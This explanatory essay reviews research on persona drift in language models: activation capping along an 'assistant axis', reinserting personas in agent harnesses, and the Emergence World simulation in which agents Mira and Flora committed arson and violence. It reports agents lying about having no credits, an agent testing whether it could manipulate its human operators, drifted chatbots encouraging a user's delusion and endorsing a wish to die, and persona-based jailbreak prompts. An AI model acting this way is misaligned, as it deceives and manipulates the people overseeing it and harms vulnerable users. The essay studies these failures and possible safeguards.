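The smallest model in each of the three open families was the most stable. But small models often replied that they were AI systems and had no personal life to discuss, which left little for later answers to contradict. Larger models invented personal details, including regrets. Choi and colleagues suggest that these inventions then shaped the models' later answers about themselves. If that is right, a model can write part of its own persona in passing, much as Bram did when it wrote "Ada is my rival." The researchers based this suggestion on reading the conversations and did not test whether removing the invented details would stop the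 drift.

The table also counts a score as stable if the tests detected no change, so a trait with very noisy answers could pass as stable. The nine models are now old, and the trend with model size may not hold for current ones.

Giving the models a persona made Llama 3.1 405B steadier but made little difference to GPT-4o. Without a persona, Llama had seven stable scores out of 40 and GPT-4o had five. With outgoing, goal-oriented personas, Llama had 16 and GPT-4o had two. With emotionally sensitive personas, Llama had ten and GPT-4o had six.

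### The direction that separates the assistant from other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than its output, which questionnaires and probes measure. They studied the helpful assistant persona that developers train chatbots to present by default, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

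The researchers first drew up 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether the answers were in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector for each role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. Subtracting the average role from the ordinary self gives the assistant axis:

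*v* = mean(default assistant) − mean(roles)

The larger the projection of the current activations *h* onto this axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, the more closely the model resembles its default assistant at that moment.

Any two groups of vectors will differ, so *v* might have mattered little. Lu and colleagues therefore also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction lay close to *v*, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. So the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant.

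Pushing the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. When Qwen's system prompt cast it as a debugger and a user asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. Even before assistant training, models pushed toward the assistant end were more likely to complete "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant. The researchers conclude that the assistant persona builds on helpful human characters that a model has already learned from its training text.

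### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested how the persona shifts during a conversation by having three other models play users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects and gave the tested models no system prompt. The models stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI systems are aware. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

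The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer had moved from the previous one. The model's position depended mainly on what it had just read and much less on where it had been before. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept it near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. If agents work the same way, a hostile tone may last for days only when hostile messages or memories keep appearing in the prompt.

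Drift also made harmful answers more likely. In one experiment, the first turn gave the model one of the 275 roles and an ordinary question, and the second asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. A role's meaning matters too. "Demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel", although both were about equally far from the assistant. "Partner" and "rival" could therefore have different effects even if both moved an agent equally far.

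The case studies show that persona drift can have serious results. A simulated user who believed they were awakening an AI mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen then told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." It encouraged another user to withdraw from everyone else. Llama expressed growing attachment to a distressed user over many turns and finally endorsed the user's wish to die. The models' replies escalated, but so did the users' messages, so these cases don't show that a drifted persona gets worse by itself.

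In one case, Qwen moved in the opposite direction. Prompted to act as a broker of inside information, it gave unethical advice, but several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back toward the assistant end. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift as well as to measure it. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

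*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5 and *v* has length 1. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections recorded across all the role-play and default answers, which was close to the assistant's average. They applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of such answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, these prompts had worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a cut of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

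The researchers also replayed the case studies with capping on and the same user messages. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama recognized the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. Keeping the messages fixed isolates the effect of capping on the models' answers, but a real user would have responded to the new answers.

Activation capping keeps a model in the persona its developer chose. It would not help Bram remain a council leader, and it might weaken a role that is very different from the assistant. With capping on, Qwen still took the role of the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering, and the users in their drift experiments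 were mostly simulated.

### Forty episodes with two kinds of memory

An agent may run for much longer than a 15-turn conversation. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 play pairs of characters through chains of 40 episodes. In each episode, the characters had private goals, such as persuading a friend to donate to a charity. The memory contained either full transcripts of all earlier episodes or a 200- to 300-word summary of each, covering what had happened, which negotiation tactics the characters had used, and what they had learned about each other.

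GPT-4 rated how believable each character was from 0 to 10, but it gave generous scores late in the chain and missed obvious failures. The researchers added a checklist of eight faults, including repeated sentences and confusion with the other character's identity. Each fault lowered the rating by five points, so a character first rated 9 dropped to 4 after one fault and 0 after two. This penalty is severe, so the scores are more useful for comparing the two kinds of memory than for judging any one conversation.

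With full transcripts, all three models became less believable and less successful at reaching their goals as the episodes accumulated, and GPT-4o declined the most. Characters confused their own identity with their partner's and pursued goals from earlier episodes. The software supplied each character's profile at every turn, so a missing description cannot explain the decline. The input also contained a growing record of another character speaking, and Goel and Zhu argue that the models had trouble telling the two characters apart. Li and colleagues' chatbots had a similar problem on a smaller scale when they began to follow their partners' instructions.

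Summaries helped these models stay in character. With them, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed near the top of both scales through the chain, and Llama declined much less than without them. For GPT-4o, 300-word summaries worked better than 50-word ones, and 1,000-word summaries worked worst.

The summaries were less useful when characters had to draw on earlier episodes. Goel and Zhu wrote five harder episodes, including one in which a character could win a favor by recalling an earlier favor. The models stayed in character but reached fewer of their goals, while human players did as well as before. GPT-4o's average goal score in these episodes was 6.9 with summaries and 5.9 with no memory. An agent can therefore stay in character over many episodes while making little use of what happened in them.

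### Stated once or inserted at every turn

A role "stated once" may or may not remain in the model's input. In Li and colleagues' test, the system prompt stayed at the beginning of the input while other text accumulated after it. A harness can also stop sending the role, leaving only the past conversation in which the model played it. Two studies from 2026 help separate these cases.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an unplanned failure in an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received regular automated messages prompting it to check for tasks. In February 2026, the agent stopped answering as Paul, referred to Paul as somebody else, and told its user that it couldn't send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using at the time. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated automated messages may have gradually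 displaced the persona. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation.

This happened because the harness included the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history stayed intact.

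Fraile Navarro then compared the two conditions directly. When the harness inserted the persona at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it inserted the persona only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed in at least one of three ways, such as treating Paul as another person. The failure rate was no higher after 15 automated messages than after one. Restoring the persona to the system prompt fixed the problem in all ten sessions that tested this.

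Conversation history could sometimes make up for the persona missing from the system prompt. After a conversation with a person that contained plenty of material about Paul, none of 20 sessions treated Paul as somebody else. Most sessions did so when they had a single automated exchange instead. Those exchanges were also short and contained little about Paul, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from that of the lack of personal detail.

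Normal conversation was a poor sign that the persona had returned. Some agents resumed an ordinary conversation after the user corrected them. When the user then asked, "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt. Leins and colleagues worried about the reverse pattern, in which models describe a persona correctly but no longer act it out. The experiments used one older model and one harness. They also compressed the schedule of automated messages, so they don't show what happens over weeks.

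Leins and colleagues tested whether restating a persona preserves behavior. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models each played a student with ADHD symptoms who was telling a friend about school. The study included 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four messages on a scale from 0 to 54. In most conditions, software inserted extra text before some of the student's replies, either on a fixed schedule or when the ratings had moved too far from their starting point. The last column of the table compares how fast the ratings declined after the eighth message, when the insertions could begin to have an effect.

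| Text inserted | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about specific behaviors | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

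All the methods slowed the drift without stopping it. The most effective one used another model to compare the student's recent behavior with the first ratings and write an instruction about whatever had changed. That comparison used the same list of symptoms as the final scores, so part of the 87% may reflect coaching on the symptoms being scored.

Each insertion stayed in the input for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.82 points over stretches with the full persona inserted and fell by 5.19 over stretches without it, though the second figure includes the steep decline at the start. This pattern suggests that restating the persona works only briefly. Using five insertions instead of three helped only slightly. No condition restated the persona before all 14 of the student's replies, so the study can't show whether doing so would have kept the symptoms stable.

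The two studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. Both kept the persona in the system prompt throughout. Fraile Navarro checked which identity the agent answered from and found that Paul remained Paul, while Leins and colleagues checked how strongly the agent behaved in character and found that the students lost most of their symptoms. A label that the harness inserts at every turn may keep an agent calling itself the leader without keeping it acting like one.

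A reminder can also work for reasons unrelated to the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for drift in long coding sessions, tested a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated an answer format. The exchange improved compliance with four other formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo with the same structure but no persona did just as well. The neutral sentence about Ada would be the placebo in a test of Bram's label.

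### Roles that are too firm or too loose

Some change in an agent's persona is desirable in a simulation of social life, although most of this research treats drift as a fault to correct. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) illustrate this in *Too Human to Model* with a thought experiment in which 100 agents decide, over many simulated years, whether to adopt a new technology. One of them, Stony, is a cautious traditionalist. If Stony adopts the technology because an enthusiast named Novy falsely tells him that the two of them once saw it work well, his role is too loose to last. If Stony still refuses after decades in which prices, products and his friends' habits have all changed, his role is too rigid and his behavior stagnates.

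Zeng and colleagues want agents to change for reasons that a reader can trace through the agents' conversations and earlier reflections. They present no data on how often agents' roles change too easily or not easily enough, but Isabella's role in Smallville looks too loose, and Altera's instruction to keep the current goal may have made its villagers' roles too firm.

The methods that reduce drift preserve mistaken roles as well as well-founded ones. Leins and colleagues point out that these methods can preserve a profile that was inaccurate from the start. Inserting "Ada is my rival" at every turn would likewise preserve a conclusion that Bram drew from a single vote. Emergence World inserts relationship labels at every turn but also gives agents a tool to change them, so how long a label lasts depends partly on whether the agent uses the tool.

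## The agents in Emergence World who labelled each other romantic partners

In the spring of 2026, two agents named Mira and Flora declared each other romantic partners. They also set dozens of fires in their simulated town, and Mira later voted for her own removal from it. The town ran on Emergence World, software from the New York company Emergence AI that puts an agent's relationship labels back into its prompt at every turn. The published figures support a weaker link between the label and the fires than press accounts of a love story ending in arson suggest, partly because the town gave its agents many other reasons to misbehave.

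### Five towns with the same ten characters

Akkil and colleagues compared five worlds over 15 days each. In four of them, a single model ran all ten agents, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth world mixed the four models. Every world had the same characters, with the same names and professions. In the mixed world, Mira and Flora ran on Gemini, as did Anchor, the town's conflict mediator. Kade and Lovely ran on Claude, and the other five agents ran on Grok or GPT-5-mini.

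The agents' energy fell constantly, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also steal. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software included a tool for each, because the researchers wanted to see how agents would handle real moral dilemmas.

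Agents could propose laws at the town hall, and a proposal needed 70% support to pass. A separate software agent then carried out the decision, which could include removing a resident.

Agents set relationship labels with the tool assign_relation, whose 20 types included romantic partner. Each label applied in only one direction, so Mira and Flora each had to assign it to the other. In Mira's prompt, the entry might then have read "Flora (romantic partner, high trust, warm), 140 interactions," followed by a sentence explaining the bond.

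Agents used separate tools to write and read their diaries, and the standard prompt had no diary section. Mira's diary entries about Flora could therefore affect a later decision only if Mira opened the diary or the software carried their content into a summary. The partner label and the high-priority "soul" entries needed no such step, but none of the accounts report that either agent wrote the relationship into its soul.

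### Did worlds with more relationships have more crime?

Akkil and colleagues measured relationships in three ways. The first, which they call bonds, is the share of possible one-way links that agents declared at any time during the run. Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90 possible links, and the Gemini agents declared 43 of them, for a score of 0.48. The second is the share of the 20 relationship types that the agents used. The third, Simpson's *D*, measures how evenly the links are spread across types:

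*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of links of type *i*. If all links are the same type, *D* is 0. If half are collaborators and half are rivals, *D* is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

The table lists these scores alongside the number of successful crimes that Akkil and colleagues reported in a May 2026 post on the company's website. It leaves out the Grok world, where 183 crimes took place in about four days before all the agents died.

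| World | Agents alive at the end | Bonds | Types used, out of 20 | Simpson's *D* | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.68 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.38 | 12 | 0.81 | 352 |
| Claude | 10 | 0.36 | 5 | 0.65 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00 | 2 |

Crime was highest in the world with the most bonds and almost absent in the world with almost no bonds. The correlation between bonds and crimes across the four worlds is about 0.71, but with only four data points it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Claude and mixed worlds had nearly the same bonds score, yet one had no crimes and the other had 352.

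A fifth data point would not help much, because each world had a different model or mix of models. A model that often declares relationships may also commit crimes often, without either behavior causing the other. The GPT-5-mini agents also had less time both to form relationships and to break rules, because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive and all died within seven days.

The ranking of the worlds also depends on which kind of misconduct is counted. The world with the most links was among those with fewer verified deceptions. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the record of credits and other logged facts, and verified 18 deceptions in the Claude world, 12 in the mixed world, five in the Gemini world and none in the GPT-5-mini world. The Claude count excludes 11 further statements made as part of declared experiments in deception. In a typical lie, an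 agent with unspent credits announced that it had none and would shut down, then asked others for help.

The scores also don't distinguish a partner from a rival. The bonds score shows that agents used the labels, but it counts a link that an agent dropped after an hour the same as one that lasted two weeks. The individual agents are more informative about how long the labels lasted and any effect they had on behavior.

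### What happened to Mira and Flora

ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) describes Mira and Flora as labelling each other "romantic partners." Disturbed by the town's failing government, they set fire to the town hall, a seaside pier and an office tower. Mira then broke off the relationship. Other agents had meanwhile drafted an "agent removal act" because the pair's behavior worried them, a detail ThePrint takes from The Guardian. Mira voted for her own removal and left Flora a last message: "See you in the permanent archive."

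In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues write that Mira cast the deciding vote after a breakdown in both governance and the relationship. In the diary line they quote, she does not mention Flora and calls the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence."

The post describes Mira as voluntarily participating in her own termination, which is closer to what happened than ThePrint's description of the vote as suicide. The town's constitution required 70% of all agents to approve a proposal, so if all ten were alive, Mira's vote could make the difference only if six others also supported her removal.

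Accounts differ on which world this was. The blog alphai.cz (2026) places the couple in the Gemini-only world, whereas ThePrint places them in the mixed world. The mixed world fits the survival figures better. All ten agents in the Gemini world were alive at the end, and no world added new agents, so nobody could have been removed from it. The same argument rules out the Claude world. The GPT-5-mini agents never cast a vote, and ThePrint says this pair ran on Gemini, which rules out the Grok world. Only the mixed world had both a Mira on Gemini and enough deaths to include hers.

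This reasoning depends on the episode coming from the same run as the published figures. The researchers published one of several runs of each world, and they don't explicitly say that Mira's removal happened in that one. Still, in the mixed-world figures, Mira and Flora are by far the town's main offenders, which fits the story.

### Did the label come before the first fire?

The order of events is less certain. In alphai.cz's account, the two agents were a couple for several days, wrote diaries to each other and took part in town government before they turned to arson. ThePrint gives the same order, but neither account includes the date when the agents labelled each other partners.

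Akkil and colleagues report that Flora's arson campaign began with three buildings on Day 4. Press accounts give the same number of buildings, but the paper doesn't name them and attributes the fires to Flora alone. If these were the couple's first fires and followed several days of romance, the agents would have labelled each other partners near the start of the run. That is possible, but the paper never mentions the romance.

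Mira or Flora may have broken other rules even earlier, before either declared the other a partner. An automated classifier that reviewed every action in the five worlds flagged five actions in the mixed world on the first date in its record and another 18 on the second. But those flags include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, and the published totals don't identify the agents responsible.

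The published accounts do not establish that the label came first, but the software logged every tool call, so the company's database should contain the exact time of each declaration. Akkil and colleagues say in the paper that logs for the representative runs are available. On an earlier version of the project's repository page, they listed the paper as forthcoming and the tool-call data as "coming soon."

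The log could also show whether the label ended with the relationship. An agent can break up with another in conversation without changing the relationship record, and its prompt would then still describe the other agent as a romantic partner. It isn't clear from the accounts whether Mira changed her record. If she did, the fires before and after that change would be worth comparing, particularly if Flora's continued to increase.

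### Two totals for the same crimes

The number of fires is also uncertain. One table in Akkil and colleagues' paper lists 28 by Flora, but an appendix gives 56, with the daily count rising from three on Day 4 to 12 on Day 12. The second figure is twice the first, so the appendix may have counted some events twice. It may instead have credited Flora with everyone's fires, since 56 is close to the table's total of 55 for the whole town (28 by Flora, 25 by Mira and two by Anchor). In that case, the rise from three to 12 a day, which is the clearest published sign of escalation, would describe the town and not Flora alone. The researchers don't explain the difference.

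The totals for all crimes differ too. The table for the mixed world adds up to 237, while the company's post gives 352, a figure repeated in Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Counting 56 fires for Flora instead of 28 would raise the table's total only to 265. The two totals may use different definitions of a crime. The paper's general definition includes punches, thefts and arson, but its table also seems to include a threat, because one of the three offenses it lists for Kade was an act of intimidation. The automated classifier counted 600 crimes, but the researchers warn that it overcounts. Counts for the Grok world also differ, with 183 in the company's post and 204 in ThePrint.

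Despite these discrepancies, Mira and Flora committed most of the offenses. They committed 216 of the 237 in the table, or 91%. If the true total was 352 and other agents committed all 115 of the missing offenses, the pair would still be responsible for 61%.

### The evidence that the label drove the crimes

The best evidence that the partner label influenced behavior is that crime was concentrated in one couple. Each agent's prompt named the other and described their bond, and the two reportedly burned buildings together. The label could plausibly make an agent more willing to join in its partner's crimes or to treat its partner's enemies as its own.

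Anchor is a useful comparison because it lived in the same town, ran on the same model, and has no romantic partner in any of the accounts. The table shows offenses as a share of all actions. The action counts are estimates calculated from the published offense counts and rates.

| Agent | Violent acts | Thefts | Fires | Offenses as a share of actions | Approximate actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
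| Flora | 77 | 9 | 28 | 7.8% | 1,460 |
| Mira | 66 | 11 | 25 | 3.1% | 3,290 |
| Anchor | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% | 500 |

Anchor committed three offenses in 500 actions. At Mira and Flora's combined rate of about 4.5%, it would have committed around 23. That gap is too large to be due to chance alone, so something about Mira and Flora, or their circumstances, was different.

Most of the gap, however, comes from violence, and very little comes from arson. Mira set 25 fires in about 3,290 actions. At that rate, Anchor would have set about four fires. It set two, and the difference could easily be chance. Anchor, which had no reported partner, may therefore have been nearly as likely to set fires as Mira, although arson is the crime that press accounts connect to the romance.

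The comparison also depends on when Anchor was active. Anchor took few actions, possibly because it died early, before the worst of the disorder. The classifier had flagged 70 actions in the mixed world after five days and 410 after eleven. An agent that acted only in the first few days would have had less to retaliate against and fewer crimes to copy. But the number of actions is a poor guide to how long an agent lived. Flora took fewer than half as many actions as Mira and was reportedly still setting fires on Day 12.

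Mira and Flora look less unusual when compared with the Gemini-only world, where offenses made up 5.3% of all actions. Their combined rate was lower than that, as was Mira's own. Gemini agents can therefore have a high crime rate without a romance. Flora's rate was above the Gemini-only average, but it was also two and a half times that of Mira, who had declared the same type of relationship.

The Gemini-only world may be the wrong baseline, because living among other models can change an agent's behavior. Agents on Grok committed offenses in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only world but 0.4% in the mixed one. If living in the mixed world reduced Gemini agents' offense rate as much, Anchor's low rate was normal and the couple's was unusual. If it didn't, the couple behaved much like other Gemini agents, and Anchor was the exception. The published data aren't enough to tell which is right.

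The researchers did not rerun the same town with the partner label deleted partway through, which would help show whether the label affected the agents' later behavior. They also did not try a memory transplant, which could show whether the behavior moved with the memories or stayed with the model.

### What the instructions encouraged

Some of the other explanations are in the text the agents received. The prompt told every agent to use physical interactions, listing hugs, kisses and flirting, and added, "If you feel strongly about someone, SHOW it with a physical action." The designers also included "romantic partner" among the 20 relationship types. alphai.cz reports that Mira and Flora became a couple without any instruction. Nobody told those two to pair up, but the idea of romance was already in the prompt.

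The same prompt rewarded aggression. Each agent had four needs, including influence, which declined over time. The prompt listed several ways to restore it, such as writing a good blog post, getting a proposal accepted, or asserting "social dominance" through physical interactions. The examples of these interactions included punching and intimidating as well as kissing and hugging, but the next sentence described physical violence as criminal. About two-thirds of the couple's offenses (143 of 216) were violent acts, which the prompt had described as both useful and illegal.

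Other passages favored action of any kind. According to the prompt, agents would lose energy and influence if they only observed. The town's constitution counted only changes to the state of the world as action and treated speech as secondary. This definition was presumably meant to encourage building and research, but it also included setting fire to the town hall.

The description of the arson tool called arson an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos." The descriptions of the punching and stealing tools set no such condition and stated only that the acts were illegal and what might follow. An agent could meet the arson condition by describing itself as vengeful, so a self-description could plausibly affect its decision to use the tool. But the label Mira and Flora are known to have chosen, "romantic partner," does not meet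 that condition as something like "avenger" would.

All ten agents received this general text, so it can't explain why two of them committed most of the crimes, but their assigned roles differed. Flora was the resource strategist, told from the start to build loyalty or destabilize rivals. Her role also called for an economy that punished inaction. Mira was to run social experiments, test other agents' trust and learn to predict their behavior well enough to engineer particular outcomes. When she began testing whether billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, she was doing something close to her assigned role, though the post presents it as a surprise.

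Roles alone don't explain the agents' behavior well either. Anchor's role was titled conflict mediator but was the most openly aggressive of the three. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations listed as one way to do so, yet Anchor committed only one violent act. Kade, a risk researcher, committed offenses in 0.07% of actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed world and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the Grok-only world. The population changed along with the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, but a gap of about fifty times suggests that the role description mattered less than the combination of model and surroundings.

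The partner label could have influenced behavior together with the prompt, the tools and the roles. For example, Flora might have declared a partnership to follow the instruction to build loyalty, then acted with Mira against the rivals her role led her to expect. In that case, the label would have affected her behavior while also serving her assigned role. Removing the label and the line about rivals in separate runs would test how much the label and the role each contribute.

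### Kade's retaliation

On Day 10 of the mixed world, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Flora had already burned Kade's home and the shared library twice each. Kade told her, "You burned my home twice," and also mentioned 27 burned buildings. The threat and the two thefts were Kade's only offenses in 4,122 actions. In the Claude-only world, the agent with the same name and role committed no offenses in 1,826 actions.

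Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent's conduct moves toward the norms of the agents around it. The paper's figures show that one Claude agent committed intimidation and theft, on one day and against one other agent, although the company's post attributes this behavior to "Claude-based agents." Lovely, the second agent on Claude, lived through the same fires and committed no offenses in about 4,000 actions.

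The difference between Kade's two records is also weak evidence. At a rate of three offenses in 4,122 actions, we would expect 1.3 offenses in 1,826 actions, and would see none about a quarter of the time by chance. Retaliation is a convincing explanation because all three acts targeted the agent who had burned Kade's home, and Kade gave the fires as the reason.

Kade may have labeled Flora a rival or an enemy by then, but nobody has reported it, and Kade's memory of the burned home could explain the theft without such a label. If the couple's label contributed to Flora's fires, it also contributed indirectly to the theft, even though Kade was outside the relationship.

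Another possible explanation is that agents copy one another. Akkil said in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. Partners who spend their time together would see a lot of each other's behavior, so Mira and Flora could have escalated by copying each other's misconduct. In that case, the label would only mark which two agents were often in the same place. Akkil was describing a pattern in the simulation and gave no figures, so the remark can't show how much of the couple's behavior copying would explain.

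### The role of time and the limits of one town

Violence in the Grok world began within hours of the start. Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor hit back within the same minute, and a little over an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had committed offenses by the end of the first day. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers believe the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Mira and Flora's relationship did need time to form and fail, but personalities that evolve over weeks are unlikely to explain crimes on the first day. The model and the situation it was placed in seem a more likely cause.

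In the mixed world, the number of crimes rose steeply and then leveled off. The paper suggests that the behavior may have reached saturation or that the agents developed some restraint. The company's post mentions a simpler possible explanation, which is that seven of the ten agents died. Mira, who had committed more than 40% of the offenses in the table, was presumably one of them, so crime could have leveled off without any change in how the surviving agents behaved.

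Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they published only one run of each world, always used the same ten characters and roles, and used cheaper models instead of each company's best. They say that each world's general character was consistent across repeated runs, though the numbers varied. They don't say whether Mira and Flora became a couple each time. If the two did, that would suggest that their roles, their names or the model made the match likely. If they became a couple in only some runs, the researchers could compare the crimes in runs with and without the romance. That would be better evidence than any now available, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because whatever brought the two together in some runs might also have made them violent.

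Shaastra interviewed two people outside the company about the general difficulties of simulated societies. Adam Binksmith, co-founder of AI Digest, described its long-running public experiment with agents, the AI Village, as an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study and not a controlled experiment. That description could fairly apply to Emergence World too. James He, whose company simulates how groups of people respond to events, pointed out that models learn from the internet, where people treat each other very differently from how they do in person. He was talking about forecasts of human opinion, but his point also applies to Mira and Flora. A model trained on many stories of doomed couples can continue one convincingly once the prompt has supplied a romance, a failing town and a way to start fires.

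### Blocking the act instead of the motive

To make agents safer, Akkil and colleagues recommend runtime gates rather than control over the agents' labels. These gates are checks in the software that runs the agents. When a model requests an action, the gate tests whether certain conditions hold and blocks the action if they don't, whatever the model has written or concluded. Emergence World already had simple gates. An agent could vote only at the town hall, and some joint activities needed the other agent's consent.

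Arson also had a gate, but a very weak one, since the agent only had to be at or near the building. A stricter gate could require a signed authorization that no agent could issue to itself. Mira and Flora might then have written about burning the town hall, and even tried to, without starting a fire. This protection would work equally well whether the cause was a partner label, the wording of a role or a copied habit, because it doesn't depend on knowing why an agent wants to do something.

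The researchers' argument for gates relies partly on mathematical results about the limits of training. In one of these, Wolf and colleagues show that if a model has any chance of producing a behavior, a prompt of limited length can bring it out. The result concerns prompts designed by an adversary, and nobody was attacking Mira and Flora, so extending it to agents that drift over two weeks is an analogy and not a proof. The practical case is easier to accept, because three of the town's agents committed arson although every agent had read that it was criminal.

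Gates work best on acts that require a particular tool, but much misconduct doesn't require one. The Claude agents who lied about having no credits did so in ordinary speech, which the town could hardly have blocked without also blocking honest requests for help. Operators also have to decide in advance which outcomes the gates should prevent. Mira's removal required a vote with a 70% threshold, one of the town's strictest checks, and the software carried it out because the agents had reached that threshold.

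## What happens when agents' memories are swapped

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) transplanted memories between one authoritarian agent and 20 ordinary ones. They also ran the same society ten times to see which relationships would form again, a question that Smallville's single run and the story of Mira and Flora do not answer.

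### Ten runs of the same world

Each run had 50 agents with no goals, jobs or assigned relationships. The researchers gave each agent a fixed persona from a public collection of synthetic biographies and an empty memory that only that agent wrote in. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. The software woke an agent when it had a notification or had been inactive for 30 minutes. The agent then chose whether to read, write to someone, save a memory or stop.

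All the agents used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with downloadable weights, and each run lasted about 70 hours. The ten runs started from identical conditions and diverged only because of chance variation in the model's output and the timing of agents' turns.

At 11 checkpoints, the software saved every agent's persona, memory and conversation history. The researchers rebuilt the agents from these files outside the running world and gave the copies tests, including personality questionnaires. The originals carried on with no record of the tests. This matters for labels such as "rival", because an agent asked during the run whether Ada is its rival might save its answer as a memory.

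### From many contacts to a few pairs

In the first hours, almost all the agents were in contact with one another. By hour 65, most of the remaining contact was within a few pairs. The researchers counted a pair as in contact in any hour when one agent messaged, mentioned or read the other. They described each pair's history with a four-state model, which gives the chance of moving from one state to another in the next hour.

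| State of the pair | Definition | What happens in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| New | Never in contact | May make contact |
| Brief | In contact for fewer than seven hours in a row | 56.5% fall silent; 4.2% become lasting |
| Lasting | In contact for seven or more hours in a row | 81.4% stay lasting |
| Silent | In contact before but not now | 1.4% resume contact |

The longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to continue. The chance of contact in the next hour leveled off near 90% after seven hours in a row, so the researchers used seven hours as the threshold for "lasting" contact. Even at 90% an hour, a pair has only about a one-in-three chance of going another ten hours without a gap.

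Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, and about 81 of those pairs became lasting in an average run. The researchers wanted to know whether the same pairs formed again in other runs, but some will recur by chance because sociable agents have many partners in every run. To estimate how much repetition chance alone would produce, they shuffled the partners in each run while keeping each agent's number of partners the same, and repeated this 400 times.

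| Runs in which a pair became lasting | Pairs observed | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549.1 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| At least 7 | 1 | 0.05 |

Some pairs recurred more often than chance predicts, but of the 544 pairs that formed a lasting relationship in at least one run, only 23 did so in four or more. Most of the relationships in any single run would not have appeared in another.

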